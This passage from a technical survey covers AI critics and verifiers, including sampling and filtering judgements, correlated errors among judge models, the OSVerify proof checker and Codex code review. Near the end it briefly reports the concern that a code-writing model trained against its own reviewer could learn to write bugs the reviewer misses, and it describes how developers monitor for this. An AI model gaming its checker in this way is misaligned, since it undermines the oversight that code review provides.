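Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model to predict whether a judgement is correct. It scores every sampled judgement, and only the better-rated half count towards the totals. The table gives the critic's average score on benchmarks for choosing the best answer:

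| Judgements sampled | All judgements | Better-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Without the filter, going from eight judgements to 32 added only 0.4 points. Eight judgements with the filter scored higher than 32 without it. Using only the top-rated judgement of the 32 scored 71.5, so combining several still helped after filtering.

These gains look larger than they would be in practice, because the starting score of 67.9 comes from random sampling. A single judgement scored 69.9 when the critic always chose its most likely next word. Compared with that score, 32 judgements added 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it.

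Sampling more critiques helps only if their scores vary. CLoud, another type of critic that Liu and colleagues tested, gained just 0.3 points from eight samples. It wrote different critiques each time but gave nearly the same scores.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares averaging with voting for combining judgements from differently worded prompts. On three sets of human ratings, the average score correlated with the human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, and the most common score at 0.44 to 0.47. Accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. The paper likens this rule to human studies that discard items without enough agreement, so the higher correlations may partly reflect easier items.

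A model can also read all the critiques and write a final one. *RTLC* (2026) uses the same model to write the initial critiques and the final one, so that a convincing minority argument can override the majority. The final critique disagreed with the majority vote on 24 test items and was right on 18 of them.

### Shared blind spots

If all the critiques come from one model, they also share its gaps in knowledge. A panel of different models should be more independent, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured by how much. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the models' errors, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is approximately

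*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *n* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models cannot raise the number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6 here. Five models already give an average of 1.96.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers, since a voting rule cannot recover information that none of the models supplied. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

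More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that chose the better of two responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
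| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Adding small models to the panel provided more independent evidence, but the three leading models alone were the most accurate on this test. On a second test, of response safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding more independent critics helps only if they are good enough at the task.

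These experiments tested choices and labels instead of written critiques, but agreement can also hide errors in longer work. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted professional tasks in areas such as banking and law ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

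VeriHarness therefore uses the attempts to decide what to investigate. The same model checks disputed claims against the source files and, in a separate session, looks for errors in claims that all the attempts share. Across five benchmarks, a single attempt by Opus 4.8 scored an average of 49.6, and majority voting scored 50.4. Choosing an attempt after these checks raised the average to 53.7, and also correcting the errors they revealed raised it to 56.1.

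Errors shared across attempts remained hard to find. Choosing among ten attempts with VeriHarness gained 6.1 points over their average score on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived a check, the model had verified a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

### Dividing compute between answering and checking

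A developer with a fixed budget can use it to write more candidate answers or to check each one more carefully. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that submits a random answer from those its critic accepts. Let *v* be the share of candidates that are valid, *A* the false acceptance rate and *F* the false rejection rate. A candidate is both valid and accepted with probability *a* = *v*(1 − *F*), and the critic accepts any given candidate with probability *s* = *a* + (1 − *v*)*A*. With *N* candidates, the chance of submitting a valid answer is

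(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

Suppose that 20% of the candidates are valid and that the critic rejects 10% of those. The table compares two false acceptance rates:

| Candidates | False acceptance rate of 20% | False acceptance rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% |
| 16 | 53% | 69% |

With a single candidate, the critic can only lower the success rate, which is 20% when the answer is submitted unchecked. With 16 candidates, the success rate is almost at its limit of *a*/*s*, and only a better critic can improve it further. Iyengar found the same pattern in software repair. With one proposed patch per issue, filtering by a model's verdict lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A lenient threshold worked best with two patches, and a stricter one with four or more.

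Whether repeated checks improve a critic depends on the task. Iyengar studied answers by Llama 3.1 70B that eight model judges had assessed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six judges. One randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of nine random draws from the eight judges accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the vote slightly lowered the share of accepted answers that were right.

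On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the system's success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. When a check cost as much as an answer, the best division of the budget therefore differed between the two tests:

| Checks per answer | Loss on MATH-500 | Loss on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
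| Always nine | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| Chosen from a small labelled trial | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

The losses are measured against the best division in hindsight and averaged over several budgets. A developer should repeat such a trial after changing the model that writes the answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. Adjusting the threshold for each model removed this difference.

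The choice of critic also affects whether checking is worth the extra compute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example above, with many candidates, the gain is 33 percentage points for the weaker critic (53% − 20%) and 49 for the stronger one.

Among open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, critics helped most when they checked answers from another model family and least when they checked their own. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared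 with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

With newer models, choosing a critic from another company may not be enough to get an independent critique. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. They compared judges with each other, not with the model that wrote the answers, so their result does not contradict that of Lu and colleagues.

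Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Checking a proposed Sudoku solution is much quicker than finding one, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

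## Separating the search for errors from the check of each error

With pessimistic aggregation, one reported error is enough to reject an answer, so an invented error can get a correct answer rejected. A critic can reduce these wrong rejections by checking each reported error before counting it. In OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues at Stanford released in October 2026, one stage searches a solution for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious. OSVerify runs this check on every answer it evaluates, whereas meta-verification applies a similar check while a critic is being trained.

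### Why a named error is easier to judge

A critic looking for errors must search the whole solution without knowing what kind of mistake to expect, but once an error has been named, the critic has to settle only one question about one step to check it.

A proof in the Hard2Verify benchmark illustrates the difference between finding an error and checking it. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof includes the false claim that every cut inside the large rectangle must run all the way across it. To find the error, a reader has to pick out this claim and doubt it. Confirming the error then takes only a counterexample, such as a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two small squares side by side. The cut between the small squares stops halfway up, and no three pieces share a corner. The benchmark's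 experts had labelled this proof valid. Nie and colleagues found the error when they re-examined the labels, and they changed five of the 42 "valid" labels to "invalid".

They also tested the idea on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judged either whole solutions or single proposed errors, with 15 votes on each. Its AUROC was 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic gives 1.

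These two figures are not fully comparable. People had labelled the solutions, but GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, labelled the proposed errors. The 0.90 also does not measure the difficulty of the search, because the model never judges an error that the search has missed.

### The proposer and the validator

OSVerify calls its two stages the proposer and the validator. The same model usually does both jobs, in four steps:

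1. The model splits the solution into two parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again. It stops at a set depth, or earlier if a part is too small to divide. With the usual limit of two rounds, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its two halves and four quarters, though the pieces need not be equal.
2. The proposer examines each piece and lists possible errors. For each one, it quotes the passage, states the claim it is challenging, explains what is wrong and traces the effect on the result.
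3. The program merges identical complaints.
4. The validator reads one complaint at a time and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each complaint.

Both stages always see the full problem and solution, so a step should not look unjustified just because its justification is in another piece. The proposer may report that the task is incomplete only when it examines the whole solution, because a single piece would nearly always seem incomplete. A proof is incomplete in this sense if, for example, it finds a lower bound without showing that the bound is the best possible.

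The validator must first restate the exact claim that the complaint disputes. If the complaint relies on a counterexample, the validator checks that the example satisfies all the claim's assumptions. It then judges how serious the error is by the standard for that task. On Hard2Verify, a missing argument is substantial if the proof needs it and a competent reader could not easily supply it. FirstProof-Eval accepts expert proof sketches, so the same omission is minor there if the sketch gives a coherent route to the result.

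The share of "substantial" labels estimates the probability *p* that the validator considers a complaint substantial. If a solution has *k* complaints, its score is the highest of these probabilities:

*s* = max(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>).

A solution without complaints scores 0. OSVerify rejects a solution if *s* is at least the threshold *t*. An invented example shows the effect:

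| Solution | Complaint | "Substantial" labels | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | Uses a theorem outside its conditions | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Flawed proof | Skips some routine algebra | 2 of 16 | 0.13 |
| Sound proof | Leaves a step unproved | 9 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Sound proof | Misreads a definition | 1 of 16 | 0.06 |

The flawed proof scores 0.94 and the other scores 0.56, so a threshold of 0.75 rejects only the flawed one. Pessimistic aggregation of the unchecked complaints would reject both. The score uses the maximum because one fatal error invalidates a proof, however weak the other complaints are.

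### One-sided verification and the cost of expert review

In research, valid solutions are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore propose an objective called one-sided verification. The critic should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping its false rejection rate below a fixed limit. If *R* is recall, *F* is the false rejection rate and *τ* is the limit, the objective is

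maximize *R*, subject to *F* ≤ *τ*.

The benefit is a smaller workload for the experts who read whatever the critic passes. If a share *p* of the candidates is valid, the earlier formula for the number of human reviews per valid solution found becomes, with 1 − *R* as the false acceptance rate,

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)).

Suppose that 5% of the candidates are valid and the critic rejects 5% of those. The formula then simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − *R*). The table applies it to the recall that three critics based on gpt-oss-120b achieved on Putnam100, a set of 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition:

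| Critic | Recall | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0% | 20 |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

The trained version would save an expert more than three quarters of the reading that voting leaves, at the same cost in lost solutions.

### Results on three benchmarks

Nie and colleagues deliberately used weaker models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, because the latest models might simply have solved the problems themselves. They wanted to imitate research in which the critic cannot produce the answer. No critic saw the reference solutions. The table shows recall when the false rejection rate on the test solutions could not exceed 5%:

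| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote over 16 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, one judgement | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, vote over 16 | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
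| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A score of 0% means the method could meet the limit only by accepting everything. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify left an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions for human review than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The figures for GPT-5-mini imply a smaller average reduction of about 35%, mainly because voting already worked well on Hard2Verify.

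The Putnam100 results may be too favourable. The benchmark's valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote all the invalid ones, so a critic could use differences in style to help tell them apart. Hard2Verify contains only model-written solutions, and OSVerify's advantage there was smaller for both models.

The researchers also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure recall. This helps voting as well as OSVerify, but a real user has to set the threshold in advance, so in a separate test the researchers chose thresholds from 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting could not meet that target without accepting everything. With a target of 10%, OSVerify rejected 47 invalid solutions and three valid ones, while voting rejected 17 invalid solutions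 and one valid one. OSVerify's advantage on Putnam100 therefore does not depend on choosing the threshold after the fact, though the researchers did not repeat this test on the other benchmarks.

The test sets are small. Hard2Verify has 37 valid solutions and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit allows only one false rejection on each. Even a critic that rejected none of 35 valid solutions could wrongly reject up to about 8% of valid solutions in general.

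### Training the validator

A validator is easier to train than a critic that writes its own complaints, because it needs only a label for each complaint. Nie and colleagues assembled a set of 1,687 labelled complaints about competition proofs. They labelled all 903 complaints about valid solutions as not substantial. For invalid solutions, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and had it judge each complaint five times. They kept the 784 complaints that it called substantial at least three times and discarded the rest. They also left out complaints that the model already judged correctly every time.

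They then trained gpt-oss-120b with GRPO, sampling eight judgements of each complaint, and left the proposer unchanged. The reward was 1 if a judgement matched the label and 0 otherwise, with "minor" and "not real" counted as the same answer.

Training helped most when the critic was not allowed any false rejections. Without training, at least one valid solution in Putnam100 always received the highest possible score, so any threshold that rejected invalid solutions also rejected that one. The trained validator caught 85.8% of the invalid solutions without rejecting a valid one. On FirstProof-Eval, which was not used in training, recall without false rejections rose from 50.4% to 57.8%.

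Checking the complaints about invalid solutions also improved recall. Skipping that step and treating all such complaints as substantial lowered recall at the 5% limit by 4.8 percentage points on Putnam100, 2.3 on FirstProof-Eval and 0.6 on Hard2Verify. Invalid solutions can attract false complaints too, and training on these as if they were true teaches the validator to accept false complaints.

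The trained validator did slightly worse on Hard2Verify because the proposer was the weak point there. The untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every invalid solution for which the proposer had found one. Nie and colleagues then kept their validator but replaced the proposer with the method of Barkallah and colleagues, which rewrites a proof as separate blocks. This raised recall at the 5% limit from 84.7% with OSVerify's original proposer to 94.4%. The block method reached 89.6% when it used voting instead of the validator.

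### What more compute buys

With more compute, the proposer splits a proof into smaller pieces and has more chances to notice an error. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds of splitting. Many Putnam solutions were too short to split further, while the longer research proofs could be split more.

Extra compute lets the validator vote more times on each complaint, which matters most when the limit on false rejections is strict. Suppose the validator calls a harmless complaint substantial 70% of the time. Three votes will all be "substantial" 34% of the time, but 16 votes will all be "substantial" only 0.3% of the time. With few votes, a sound solution can therefore get a unanimous vote against it by chance. On FirstProof-Eval with no false rejections allowed, going from 10 votes to 30 raised recall from 38.7% to 56.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5-mini. With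 a 10% limit, a few votes were usually enough.

Voting on whole solutions did not improve in the same way. At the 5% limit, going from 16 judgements to 64, recall fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval.

However, OSVerify uses a lot of compute. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 tokens per solution: 52,000 to split the solution, 44,000 to propose errors and 92,000 to validate an average of 3.4 complaints. The researchers therefore also compared the methods at equal token budgets. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting had a recall of 41.4%, OSVerify 86.2% and the trained version 94.8%. For each budget, the researchers picked the combination of depth and votes that did best on the test solutions. This favours OSVerify because it has more combinations to choose from, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

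### Mistakes in research papers

For research mathematics, Nie and colleagues switched to the strongest models available. They used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem in its field, and it found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify was therefore more useful here for reviewing papers than for filtering them, because rejecting every paper with such a mistake would have discarded 11 sound main results.

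Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, describes two similar cases in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. In the other case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof about two bases used in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

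The Manin case suggests that the procedure can matter more than the model, since an older model caught what newer ones had missed. But these cases are selected successes. The accounts omit how many false complaints the experts had to read, so we cannot estimate precision from them. According to Liu, checking a paper typically takes one to five hours.

### Three Langlands conjectures

OSVerify can also check proofs while another system is writing them. Nie and colleagues paired it with Rethlas, a proof-writing agent, and the two systems proved three conjectures in relative Langlands duality. This theory connects integrals of certain highly symmetric functions with special values of L-functions, which encode information about numbers. Two of the conjectures concern the structure of the Plancherel algebra. The third, the automorphic commutator relation, describes what happens when the order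 of two operations is reversed. Human experts confirmed all three proofs.

Liu's *Automorphic Commutator Relations in Relative Geometric Langlands* (2026) gives details of the third proof. Rethlas used GPT-6 Astra for about 36 minutes to write it, and OSVerify used the same model for about 25 minutes to review it. OSVerify read the final draft as a whole and in ten segments, and reported no outstanding problems. Liu then checked the proof and rewrote it as a paper. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a proof in three attempts through its ordinary web interface, as did Danus, another research agent, within five hours.

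These comparisons do not isolate OSVerify's contribution, because Liu does not report a run of Rethlas without it. Rethlas also found on its own, by working through test cases, why the earlier approach to the conjecture could not be extended. OSVerify was correct to find no errors in the proof, but a less careful critic might have accepted it too. Liu also helped develop both systems and co-authored the conjecture.

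### A pipeline that reviews its own bug reports

An earlier system used a simpler version of the same idea. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a single model write, criticize and revise olympiad proofs:

1. The model writes a proof and tries to improve it.
2. Acting as a critic, it checks each step and writes a "bug report". The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
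3. In an optional step, the model reviews each item in the report and deletes complaints that it judges to be mistaken.
4. It revises the proof and returns to the second step.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row. This strictness does less harm than it would in OSVerify, because a false complaint usually leads to another revision instead of the loss of a valid solution. If the proof writer disagrees with a complaint, it is instructed to reword the passage so the critic won't misunderstand it again.

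The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, the same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena also found that the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a 2025 competition for university students from 57.7% to 94.5%.

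Huang and Yang observed that the critic seldom missed a critical error but sometimes objected to gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial. They did not measure its accuracy. Their results support the whole cycle of criticism and revision, but they did not run the pipeline without the check on each complaint, so the results do not show how much that check contributed.

### Requiring evidence with each complaint

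A critique is easier to check if the critic has to supply evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires every critique to include a witness, which is evidence that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness may be a counterexample, a failing test, a wrong calculation or a contradiction between two statements. The judge upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

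They used this rule to compare eight models without an answer key. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question entered the test only if no other model could show that the question was faulty or its answer wrong. The other models then tried to solve it, and the question's author criticized their answers. After a debate of up to five turns per side, the models not involved in the dispute acted as judges. People decided only cases where those judges were not unanimous.

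The critics claimed errors in 618 answers. The model judges unanimously upheld about 92% of these claims and rejected fewer than 2%, leaving about 7% for people to judge. Under the rules, a claim counts as rejected if the answer does not have the claimed error, even if it has another. But a critique that mixes real and invented errors still counts as upheld, whereas OSVerify judges each complaint separately.

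Even weak models seemed able to judge critiques. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of GPT-5.4, the reference. Agreement may have been high partly because many of the claims were sound, so a judge that upheld every claim would also have done well.

Witnesses work less well for missing arguments, because a true statement that a proof asserts without justification has no counterexample. Marro and colleagues therefore also let critics claim that an answer is too obscure to verify, if they identify the missing step. Judges must then decide how much explanation is enough, which is less clear-cut than checking a counterexample.

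A valid witness shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong when critics find no such witness. To look for missed errors, the researchers compared pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each was probably wrong. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This method cannot detect an error that both answers share, so the low rate among strong models does not prove that their surviving answers are correct.

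## Reviewing code in a whole repository

CriticGPT could not open other files or run tests, which is often how a developer checks whether a criticism of a program is correct. Newer critics can search a project's repository (its complete set of files) and run commands in it. OpenAI trained such a critic as part of Codex, its coding agent, and Trębacz and colleagues described it in December 2025. It reviews every pull request (proposed change) in OpenAI's own repositories, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

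### What the changed lines leave out

Most earlier review tools gave the model only a diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), sometimes with a little surrounding code. This made reviews fast, but a diff often lacks the information needed to judge the change. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a warning from GitHub's reviewer that an app could crash when a product was missing. A file outside the change showed that the app already handled missing products, which was a reason to drop the warning.

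Other files can also contain bugs that the diff does not show. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example from TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. While reviewing a change to its encryption code, Anthropic's reviewer found an older bug in neighbouring code that erased the stored encryption keys at every sync.

Trębacz and colleagues asked experienced software engineers to grade reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The access therefore made the model better at telling real problems from false ones, rather than just more or less willing to report them. Training specifically for code review improved the results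 further.

That comparison added file access and code execution together. A later experiment, in GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), comes closer to testing execution alone. GitHub's reviewer could already read files, and the company then let it run builds, tests and scripts and retrieve information from other tools. After the change, it reported more high-severity problems and fewer nitpicks, and developers gave its comments more positive feedback. GitHub published no figures for these effects.

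More context does not always improve a review. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and measured how many of the human reviewers' issues each model found. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31%. All eight did worse when the prompt also included material that a program had selected from the rest of the project. Kumar suggests that the additional text diluted the models' attention. However, the prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long and the average change added 218 lines, which left little room for useful context. The models also could not look up anything the program had left out, whereas the Codex reviewer can move from file to file to check a suspected problem.

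A reviewer must also connect what it reads in different places. *Pull Requests with Bugs* tests this with 60 questions about real GitHub code, each requiring several steps of inference. Reasoning models did up to 25% better than a non-reasoning model, though the models differed in other ways too.

### When a comment is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Their rule is to raise the comments with the highest expected value:

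value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be right saves 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes on average. If it is only 10% likely to be right, the result is 0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so raising it loses 8 minutes on average.

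If *S* is the cost saved, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the cost of a false alarm, a comment breaks even when its probability of being right is

*p* = (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

In the example, this is 15/70, or about 21%. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the costs, all in minutes:

| Case | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
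| Original example | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Serious bug | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2% |
| Complaint that is hard to check | 60 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Costly false alarm | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Nitpick | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |

A nitpick is never worth raising in this example, because checking it takes longer than it saves even if it is certainly true.

Under the original figures, a comment with a one-in-four chance of being right would still be worth raising, which would justify a fairly noisy reviewer. The argument for high precision therefore depends on false alarms doing more harm than wasting the minutes spent on them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a slow or noisy tool and then miss its correct warnings too. GitHub came to a similar view after first aiming for thoroughness in 2024. According to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, developers value comments that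 help them finish a change quickly.

The time needed to check a model's findings is hard to estimate. In a talk about the project, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment from Codex seemed wrong and it took an hour of investigation to show that it was right. Pogorelec also reports a security study by the company Forescout, which gives a rough average for a different kind of work, finding vulnerabilities in networking software. Researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidates. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and validation took about 80 hours, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability.

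Projects need different balances of precision and recall, so developers can give the Codex reviewer their own guidelines, from reporting only the most critical and certain bugs to sharing as many findings as possible. GPT-5 gains recall and loses precision as the guidelines become broader. GPT-5.1-Codex, with repository access and a purpose-built set-up, improved on GPT-5 in both recall and precision.

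### Why a training reward needs a different critic

OpenAI also uses automated checks as rewards when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no developer has to read each reported problem. A training check can also use extra information about the task, so it can enforce the exact instructions.

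A reviewer that developers use has less information about what the code should do than a critic checking training data. The specification may be incomplete, and the reviewer has to avoid claiming to know what the author intended. Suppose a critic reports that a function should return an empty list. With training data, the task description may show whether that is correct, but in a real project the critic could be inventing the requirement.

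Using one critic both to train a code-writing model and to review code could make it worse at each. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to score well with a critic may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code, which would also be harder to review. They therefore train the reviewer as a separate task within Codex.

Tolerating false alarms in training may not suit every method. In the GRPO experiments by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, false rejections mattered more than false acceptances. A critic used for training can be less precise than one used by developers, but its false alarms still do harm.

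### More compute on known bugs

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much compute the reviewer needs. They took issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different token budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the severe issues. Larger budgets mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

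This differs from the Claude 5.5 effort study, in which more effort mainly helped the models catch more wrong patches. One possible reason is that an earlier model had already found every issue in OpenAI's test set, so bugs that require unusually long deliberation are probably under-represented. The test also gives no credit for real bugs that nobody had previously reported, so it can show that a small budget is enough to find many known bugs, but it can't measure how many unknown ones a larger budget would reveal.

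The reviewer recovered fewer of the known issues in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so shared blind spots could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets of bugs. In either case, very small review budgets would cause a team that relies on coding agents to miss more issues.

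### What developers did with the comments

In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive.

These figures show that developers often find the comments worth acting on, but do not directly measure precision. A developer may make an unnecessary change because accepting the suggestion is easier than investigating it, especially when Codex can write the edit. Others may ignore a correct comment or postpone the work. The gap between 46% and 53% could also reflect differences in the authors or the changes, so it does not prove that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code.

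The figures are even weaker evidence of recall, because the 64% of Codex-written pull requests without comments may contain bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes. This is better evidence that the reviewer prevents bugs, but they give no figures or comparison group.

Trębacz acknowledged in the talk that developers have also begun to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe to deploy. This could cancel the critic's benefit. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug, and human reviewers catch 50 of the bugs while the critic catches 40. If people and the critic catch bugs independently, 30 get past both. If people stop looking because they trust the critic, 60 get through, compared with 50 before the team had a critic.

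Since Codex both writes and reviews code, training could teach it to write bugs that its reviewer overlooks. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in Codex-written and human-written changes. So far, they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The comparison is only a rough guide, because fewer comments on Codex's code could mean either that the code had improved or that its bugs had become harder for the reviewer to find.

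### Synthetic bugs and real changes

Independent tests of AI code review have had less favourable results, although none of those below tested the Codex reviewer. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 short changes with artificial bugs and 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.847 on the artificial bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. The other four models' scores fell just as sharply.

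The answer key for the real changes probably exaggerates the drop. A program generated it by treating the code that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Some of those edits only reformatted or restructured code, so a model could lose points for not reporting a bug that never existed.

Kumar and colleagues also ran two of the models on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 real pull requests and 136 human-curated issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.364, with a precision of 32.6% and a recall of 41.2%. That is less than half its score on artificial bugs, but more than five times its score on the other real changes. The two sets of real changes come from different projects, so the answer key may not explain the whole difference.

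Kumar and colleagues identify diff size as the best predictor of performance. Half of the artificial changes had five lines or fewer, while the median real change had 117. However, none of the artificial changes exceeded 40 lines and only two of the real ones had fewer than 50, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of using real code. The researchers recommend splitting large changes into smaller pieces, which might help, but they did not test this.

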